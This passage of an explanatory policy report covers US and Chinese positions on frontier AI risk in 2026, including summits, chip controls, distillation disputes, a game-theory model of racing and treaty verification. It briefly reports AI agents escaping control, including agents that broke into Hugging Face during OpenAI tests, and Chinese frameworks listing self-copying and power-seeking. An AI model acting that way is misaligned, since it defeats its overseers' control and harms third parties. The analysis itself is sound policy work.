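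3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products. Outsiders can also take control of the open-source AI agents known in China as "lobsters".
4. **Monopoly.** Some countries use national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology.
5. **Social order.** Algorithms are opaque, people can poison the data, nobody knows who is responsible for an automated decision, and the law keeps falling behind.
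6. **War.** AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one. Chen gave the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel as an example.

The list does not include AI escaping human control. The first four risks come mainly from foreign propagandists, hackers, spies and governments that restrict exports. Only the fifth is mainly about how the technology itself behaves, and there Chen worried about bias, trust and legal responsibility.

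Chen's second risk is nonetheless close to Amodei's forecast. Both men expect AI to find weaknesses and carry out complicated attacks with little human help, and think essential systems are exposed. Chen imagines a hostile country or group giving the orders, whereas Amodei also fears agents that attack without orders. Many of the same defences would help in either case. For example, a power company that fixes its software is safer from a Chinese or American spy agency and from a runaway swarm of AI agents.

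The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which adds to the confusion. When Chen asks for a system to manage AI *anquan* risks, an English reader may think of labs testing whether their models obey, but a minister of state security is likely to be thinking first of enemies. English-language reports of Chinese "AI safety" policy should name the risks it covers, because readers can't tell much from the label alone.

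Chen did not propose slowing down AI development. His article, as translated in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), opens by describing AI as the main arena of global technological competition. He calls innovation the "primary driving force" of Chinese policy and security the "baseline requirement". In his view, security measures exist to keep development on course. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026), published in the English-language state press, likewise gives the "healthy and orderly development" of AI as the purpose of Chen's system.

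### Loss of control in Chinese policy

The Chinese government has addressed loss of control elsewhere, mostly in documents that get less attention than a foreign ministry briefing. The fullest discussion is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee first published as guidance in September 2024. Its list of future risks includes AI acquiring outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. These risks are closer to what Hubinger fears than anything in Türk's letter is.

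The second version of the framework, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. It described such a loss as a possible threat to human survival and called for humans to keep the final say over AI systems. It also addressed the possibility that AI could help people build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

In the same month, Michael Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the UN Security Council. Chinese officials were including in official guidance a danger that the American government was ridiculing in public. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that both powers played the danger down. But the framework is only guidance, so a lab could agree with the passage and change nothing. Loss of control is also only one item in a long list that covers bias, privacy and illegal content.

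China's leaders have also used milder versions of the same idea. The government's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* warned of "unpredictable risks" and said that AI should always remain under human control (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and asked for early warning of risks and a system for emergencies (Xinhua, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025). That November, officials at an internet conference in Wuzhen called for legal "red lines and high lines" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (China Daily, 2025).

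Türk used the same phrase ten months later, but he wanted countries to agree on the lines, while the officials in Wuzhen were talking about Chinese law. A domestic red line can still make a lab safer, but other countries have no say over where China draws it.

### Xi's proposals and the new AI organization

Outside the UN, China has promoted its ideas mainly through the 2023 initiative and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025, with Shanghai as the organization's likely home. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he set out China's AI policy and called for openness and "win-win cooperation". The head of the Chinese AI company SenseTime praised that phrase in remarks republished by Renmin University of China (2026).

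These proposals are mostly about who gets to share in AI. In the 2023 initiative, the Chinese government says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress (Chinese text at Secrss). Amodei's plan breaks both principles because he wants democracies to coordinate first and to restrict China's chip supply in the meantime. Beijing had therefore settled on its main objection three years before he wrote the essay, and Guo was applying an existing policy.

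China emphasized the same thing at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the meeting that China was a pioneer in building AI capacity and was helping other countries share the benefits, according to Chen in the *Global Times*. Jia said he hoped the participants would narrow the divides between countries that have AI and those that don't.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, UN Secretary-General António Guterres fully endorsed the main points of Xi's Shanghai speech and promised UN support for WAICO. In the UN transcript of his own speech at the conference, Guterres warmly welcomed WAICO without letting it replace the UN. He called it a natural development of the 2023 initiative and thanked China for bringing everyone together. But he also said that AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks and that a handful of countries or companies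 could not govern it, and he named the UN's own Global Dialogue as the place where every nation was getting a seat.

Chinese labs kept releasing new models while Xi spoke about governance. Moonshot released Kimi K3 at about the time of the conference and described it as the largest open-weight model in the world. Z.ai had released a new flagship model a month earlier, Fortune reported. Open-weight models fit China's message about sharing, because anyone can download and run them. They also make loss of control harder to deal with, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

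### Why the press disagreed

News outlets reached opposite conclusions about China. The Czech news site Novinky reported in *O zpomalení vývoje AI žádá už i OSN* that the UN was now asking for slower AI development and that "Trump and China are against it". The next day, Euronews placed China alongside Europe among those who "fret" about AI and want guardrails.

Novinky's version is the weaker of the two. Its introduction supports the claim about China only with Guo's sentence, in which "fearmongering" has become "threat". This makes China appear to warn against a threat while opposing any response to it. Guo did not object to slowing down as such. The headline also attributes to Türk a demand for slower development that he did not make.

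Chinese officials were calling for controls on AI, as Euronews says, but Chen's concerns only partly overlapped with Europe's. He worried most about hostile propaganda and foreign hackers, and he also treated American export controls as a danger. European regulators would recognise his worries about opaque algorithms and personal data, but would be unlikely to accept "ideological security" as a reason for AI rules.

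Much of the disagreement arose because reporters relied on different officials. Guo was defending China against an American executive before an international audience, and those remarks alone make Beijing seem dismissive of the fears. Chen was telling Chinese officials what to guard against, so someone who read only Chen would think Beijing was sounding the alarm. Rao (2026) covered both and came closest to the truth with the headline *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

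Another common mistake was to attribute the words of state newspapers to the government. In Stan's headline, "Beijing" calls Amodei's plan a Cold War script. The *Global Times* had used nearly those words, and so had a commentary blaming America's "tech right" in the *Beijing Daily*, which is run by the city's party committee. Party newspapers rarely stray far from official policy, but they often use language that the foreign ministry avoids. Guo did not call the essay a Cold War script in the remarks that Xinhua and the Associated Press reported.

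### What Beijing accepted and what it rejected

A government can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting anyone to slow down. It can also favour a slowdown in principle but refuse one that the United States designs and leads. Much of the reporting did not distinguish between these positions. The table separates them and compares Beijing's views with Trump's, which were often described as the same in September.

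| Position | Beijing | Trump in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI carries serious risks | Accepted, with most emphasis on misuse; official guidance also covers loss of control | Called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, but left room for guardrails |
| Frontier labs everywhere should slow down | Neither endorsed nor clearly rejected | Rejected |
| Democracies should lead a slowdown while restricting China's access to chips | Rejected | Rejected the slowdown |

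Beijing and Trump differed greatly on the first position. Chinese officials were often vague about the danger and tended to blame it on foreigners, but none is known to have called it imaginary.

The second is the hardest to establish. No senior Chinese official is known to have said in September that a slowdown by all sides would be wrong, and none asked for one. Chinese policy certainly favours speed. The government's "AI Plus" programme, which Cowhig summarises in his introduction, aims to put AI into science, manufacturing, schools, hospitals and public services. Officials want adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The chief engineer of the internet regulator says in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) that AI development will remain a priority throughout the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

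These plans do not quite rule out pacing. AI Plus aims to spread the use of AI, which China could do with the models it already has. A limit on training more powerful models would therefore hinder the programme less than it would hinder Moonshot or DeepSeek, which compete to match the best American models. But if China is behind when everyone slows down, it may stay behind, so Beijing would have reason to hesitate even over a slowdown that treated both countries equally.

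Beijing flatly rejected the third position. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen in the *Global Times* that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Trump opposed Amodei's plan because he thought it would give away the American lead, while Chinese critics objected that it would preserve that lead. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed, which is closer to what the Chinese critics feared, although he may have been wrong about how long that lead was.

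At the end of August, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which officials often use to signal policy, posted that American companies must face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before serious talks could begin. The post also called for a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The demand for equal rules is reasonable, but Beijing could also cite any difference between the two countries' rules as a reason to wait.

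### What researchers in China think

Some of China's best-known scientists share the fears of Amodei and Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, met Bengio and other foreign researchers in Beijing. They agreed on red lines for AI, including that it should not deceive its developers, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The Chinese scientists had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share sale.

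Others are more worried about people. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral in China. He wrote that society might reach abundance for all, or a few companies might keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He expected AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. But he saw no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same models anyway. Zhang (2026), who translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, also quotes him saying he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to make frontier AI cheap and open to everyone.

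Liu's reason for continuing is almost the same as the one Coxon attributed to researchers at the American labs, but he draws a different conclusion from his distrust. If the worst outcome is one company's monopoly, releasing powerful models freely makes the world safer, whereas someone who fears loss of control would want fewer copies of them. Liu's post suggests that a slowdown led by Anthropic would be unpopular with some of the people who would have to carry it out, but a personal blog post is no guide to DeepSeek's policy, let alone the government's.

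Specialists outside China also doubt Anthropic's approach. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing had an obvious question for Washington: if the United States wants help with frontier safety while denying China frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, argues that Anthropic uses a sense of emergency strategically and that export controls may push China to make better chips of its own. The argument about chips depends heavily on timing. If the decisive years are the next two or three, as Amodei believes, China may not be able to replace foreign chips quickly enough, but over ten years or more the controls look much less wise.

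### Is the safety talk mainly about political control?

There are good reasons to suspect it. Chen put threats to the political system first, and his article covers "ideological security" as well as infrastructure. In the introduction to his translation, Cowhig explains that AI that produces persuasive text at industrial scale could threaten the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When Chinese regulators test a model for safety, they are partly checking whether it says anything the party forbids.

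A Chinese lab could therefore become very good at what its government calls safety and still learn little about whether its agents would break out of a test. Political filters might even give a false impression of control, because a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may behave badly when it has access to a computer network.

But censorship cannot explain everything. Officials can block political content without writing about AI copying itself or seizing power, and they had ample powers to censor the internet before chatbots existed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risk had spread from a few scientists to parts of the political leadership. The passages on loss of control in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks fit his account well. The party also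 has a selfish reason to take the danger seriously, because leaders who do not tolerate independent newspapers are unlikely to want an AI system that nobody controls.

The suspicion that the language serves diplomacy is harder to dismiss. Talk of openness and equal rights appeals to the many countries that have no frontier lab, and it makes American export controls look selfish. Chinese scholars sometimes present safety as part of a national strategy. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, writing in a Chinese university journal (2025), list faster AI development at home, the safety framework and international cooperation as parts of a single Chinese plan for global AI security, and they see no tension between faster development and the other two.

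A policy can be both sincere and good diplomacy, but its sincerity is easier to judge when the government gives something up for it. Helping poorer countries use AI wins China friends and customers, and the framework has no penalties for a lab that ignores it. Neither required Beijing to delay a Chinese model or let a foreign evaluator examine one.

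## Could the United States and China agree to slow down together?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to slow frontier AI development, and there is no public sign that either had proposed it to the other. They had agreed to keep talking about the risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Trump and Xi reached these agreements at meetings in Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Three days before the second meeting, the United States tightened its limits on the chips China may use.

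### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

The meeting planned for 24 September went ahead during a state visit from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under "human control", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026).

The United States and China began preparing for talks on AI before the summer's alarm. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold them, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on the government website gov.cn. On 4 September, three days before Türk's speech, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The two sides then discussed AI alongside trade just before the summit, according to *Chinese, US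 teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). The dialogue therefore did not start because of Türk or Amodei, though the alarm may have made it more urgent.

The two governments' official accounts nearly match. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in item seven. It lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it lists the same two items and adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry continued to call it AI.

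China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The emphasis on misuse was usual for China, and the second remark was an implicit complaint about export controls.

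Neither government announced a limit on what any lab may build. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rebuffed the American tech sector's calls to slow down. That is certainly true of Trump, but the evidence about Xi is thinner because the official accounts show him asking for human control and do not record him rejecting a slowdown.

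CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### How useful is a channel for AI incidents?

Suppose an American lab loses control of an agent during a test and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might well assume that Washington had ordered it. A quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

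But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning, so the message would need evidence, such as the lab's records of what the agent did. Labs and spy agencies on both sides would be very reluctant to share that. The sender also has to know about the incident, and OpenAI did not know about its own for weeks after its first alarm in June.

Berkowitz pointed out that the two governments had not specified which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. As of mid-November, they still had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

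Earlier channels between the United States and China have failed when the two countries needed them. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and Beijing declined. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' backing produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

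Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This is the part of the dialogue closest to pacing, since a government that learns to test models properly may eventually want to delay one that fails. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

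### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

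The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only a "major military operation". The difference is large, since armies may soon use AI in thousands of small decisions a day. Xiong's account, from the Chinese state news agency, includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement.

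Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more weapons but is vaguer. Neither promise came with a way to check it, and neither restricts what a frontier lab may train.

The AI dialogue was supposed to hold its next session in November. By 5 December there was no public record of a separate session, though AI had come up in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

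### The dispute over chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Frontier models need at least tens of thousands of these chips, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough good ones. The controls are Washington's strongest means of slowing Chinese labs without their consent.

US limits on chip sales to China have changed over time. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a share of the revenue. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own supply chain. He thought that effort was "probably many years behind".

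On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. In his September essay, Amodei had asked Washington to close this gap. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the presidents held hands and hugged briefly but left the dispute unresolved.

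Smuggling weakens the controls. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nobody outside knows how many, which would also make any future agreement harder to verify, because inspectors cannot count machines they don't know about.

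### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distilling means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

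ABC News reported that the agencies described "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. It said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build rival models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same accusation in nearly the same words in a memo before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation did not stop that summit or the next one.

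The more Chinese progress depends on distilling American models, the weaker Trump's argument that China would race past a cautious America. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American slowdown would hold back Chinese labs too, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. If the other two sources are right, China could overtake the United States during such a slowdown.

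### The race in invented numbers

A simple game shows why each government might keep racing even if both would prefer a slowdown. Each country chooses to slow down or to race, without being sure what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is a better outcome for that country.

| Result for one country (invented numbers) | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
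| It slows | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4, or 2 if the racer also bears the danger | 1 |

If the payoff for racing while the other country slows is 4, racing is better by one point whatever the other country does. If the other slows, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing.

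Now suppose that a country racing alone may also lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2. The best choice then depends on what the country expects of its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down:

- slowing is worth 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*;
- racing is worth 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1.

Slowing is better when 3*p* > *p* + 1, or when *p* is above one half. A government that gives its rival a 30% chance of slowing expects 0.9 from slowing and 1.3 from racing, so it races. At 80%, slowing is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 2.4 against 1.8 for racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

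Taken literally, Trump's posts of 14 September call the danger a hoax, which would give him no reason to lower the 4 to 2. He would then be in the first game, where slowing down is not worthwhile even if he is certain that China will do the same. The posts could also give China less reason to slow down, however seriously its officials took the danger, because officials who believed he meant them would think an American slowdown unlikely.

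Two governments can both accept that AI is dangerous and still race because they think the prize is slightly bigger than the risk. If racing while the other slows is worth 2.5, slowing is the better choice only when the rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow too. If it is worth 3 or more, slowing is never the better choice.

Verification raises *p*, because a country can check its rival's behaviour instead of guessing. It can also help in the first game if the agreement lasts for some time. Suppose one country cheats, and the other discovers this halfway through and starts racing too. The cheat gets 4 for the first half and 1 for the second, an average of 2.5, less than the 3 it would have got by keeping its word. With these numbers, inspections deter cheating if they catch it before two-thirds of the period has passed. Even a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated might then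 sign. But this works only if the country that kept its word can catch up. If AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, a few months' head start might be permanent.

The game treats each country as a single player, though six labs with different owners and interests would have to slow down. It also gives both countries the same payoffs, which is harder to defend because they start from very different positions.

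### How far behind is China?

China is far behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only one site in each country, so the 7% figure does not describe the gap in their total computing power.

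The gap between published models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the skill behind Amodei's forecast.

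Neither figure quite measures America's lead over China. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones, and some Chinese companies keep the weights of their best models private. The leading American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer. A model can also do better on benchmarks than at ordinary work.

Even so, the figures weaken the part of Amodei's plan in which democracies slow down by themselves. He hoped to gain a year or two, but a lead of three to seven months would cover only part of that. Slowing down for longer would need China's agreement.

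The computing gap makes slowing down less risky for the United States, since a country with far more chips could hope to recover if it slowed down and China did not. If slowing alone were worth 0.5 to the United States instead of 0, and racing alone were worth 2, it would need to see only a one-in-three chance that China would slow, rather than one in two, for slowing to be the better choice.

The same gap makes a joint slowdown less attractive to China, which would stay behind if both countries stopped where they are. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 1.5 to Beijing instead of 3, and racing alone is still worth 2. Racing is then better for Beijing whatever Washington does, even though Beijing believes in the danger. Under these assumptions, verification alone would not persuade China to join. Washington would also have to offer something that made slowing down worth more to Beijing.

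### Could either side check the other?

Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might verify a limit on training. Most proposals start from the chips, which are countable physical objects. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a scheme that later work builds on:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.
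2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model in its memory.
3. The lab keeps a log of how it trained each model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training, to check that the records match the log.

If one chip in a hundred has done forbidden work, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But this works only if they can sample from every chip, and smuggled chips would not be on their list.

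Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated one method would probably still face the others. But much of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested, so states could use these methods only "eventually". Because of this gap, the lab employees who signed the July statement asked Washington to support work on the tools.

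Outsiders can already do some of this. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity without any inspection treaty. It is much harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing. A lab uses the same chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions. The two activities also look increasingly alike, because in some modern training methods the model spends most of its time producing answers.

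Progress in AI is also making limits on chips less reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and restricts some research. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would have been sufficient in 2025, but warned that better methods could undermine it. If a lab can build a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, inspectors have to watch much smaller data centres.

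An agreement on pacing would be easier to check than a complete ban. Inspectors would need to confirm that six known companies test each model properly before training a stronger one, but they would not need to find every hidden computer. Evaluators inside the labs could verify much of this if they had access similar to an employee's. A secret project could still get ahead, but it would have to do without most of the country's chips and many of its best researchers. The obstacle is political, since Beijing would have to trust the evaluators inside Anthropic, and Washington would have to trust those inside DeepSeek.

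### What would cooperation look like under chip controls?

To slow down together, the United States and China would have to work out what cooperation could look like while the United States restricts China's computing power, a question Lizzi Lee raised. Lee also thought each country wanted to prevent the other from creating a technological "chokepoint" over it.

Cooperation so far has covered subjects where neither side has to give up an advantage. Teng, an analyst quoted in China Daily, recommended this approach. He listed cybercrime, attacks by non-state groups, crisis communication, safety testing and the protection of critical infrastructure, and compared such cooperation to the way Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

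That comparison answers part of Lee's question by showing that export controls do not make an agreement impossible. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, yet the two superpowers signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each let the other's inspectors into its bases. But the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, whereas today's controls restrict what a slowdown would limit. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder why they should promise to limit the size of their models when Washington is already trying to limit it through export controls.

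Supporters of the controls reply that the lead makes an agreement more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington should offer China a deal once it is clear the United States will win, because Beijing would then have little to gain by racing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei likewise imagined democracies gaining an advantage and then sharing the benefits of AI with countries that stop competing with them. In the game, having fewer chips reduces what China could gain by racing alone, and the promised benefits increase what it would gain by slowing down.

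The argument is strongest on the American side. With a comfortable lead, Washington can take more risks for an agreement because it expects to survive being cheated. History is less encouraging about the country that is behind, which may see a proposal to stop as a way to keep it there. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed to put nuclear technology under international control and to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and built a bomb. The two countries agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

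At his September briefing, Wang said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Aschenbrenner wanted something close to that kind of advantage. Bessent said in November that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He did not mention using any of that lead to proceed more cautiously.

In one possible bargain, the United States would let Chinese companies buy more computing power if the chips had built-in monitoring and the companies kept to agreed limits. This would reward China for slowing down and let Washington know where the chips were. But Beijing has reasons to distrust the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that a chip made for the Chinese market contained a "backdoor", which Nvidia denied. China's small orders for the H200 also suggest that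 it may not concede much to get American chips. Washington also cannot have monitoring built into the Huawei chips that replace Nvidia's. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is moving, the offer is worth more now than it will be in a few years.

China may still have good reasons of its own to slow down. It is behind in computing power and worried about American models attacking its networks, so it would benefit if the strongest of those models came more slowly. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the new talks within days of the summit. Neither government has said publicly what China would give up in return for slower American development.

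### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an agreement that would include both countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by his office, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

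There is no public sign that Washington or Beijing had responded by 5 December. Xi could accept the first principle easily, since he had said almost the same thing in Shenzhen eleven days earlier. Trump's officials had agreed to it for military decisions. Independent checks would be much harder for both to accept, because Trump opposed robust regulation and China had not let foreign evaluators into its labs.

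The United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration at Britain's first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, but set no limits and required no inspections. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

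The G20 works by consensus, so either country can block the compact or weaken it until it requires nothing new. Burnham planned to settle international principles before introducing a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order may help keep Britain's options open, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept independent checks that it has not yet written into its own law.

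The compact could still help with trust. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to appear to be slowing down at the other's request. A text drafted by a third country lets both accept the same rule without conceding anything to the other. The incident channel they have already agreed on could be the first part of the compact to operate.

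## What limits applied to the leading AI labs after the warnings?

In early December 2026, no law in the United States, China or the European Union limited how capable an AI model could be. The labs had to publish safety plans, report some accidents and, in China, register their public services. Most of these duties began only when a company offered a model to customers. They would have covered little of what went wrong in July, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, partly on a prototype the company never meant to sell.

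### Trump's June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. The order allows but does not require labs to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to a new model. It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", according to UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*.

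Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary process, according to a law firm summary by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). The process includes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a review period before release (Ropes & Gray, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already submitted models for security tests at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

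The review focuses on how well a model can hack. That is useful to know before release, but officials can't learn from it whether a lab can contain the model during its own tests.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal law on computer crime punishes intentional access, so prosecutors would probably struggle to use it against a company whose AI agents broke in without being asked.

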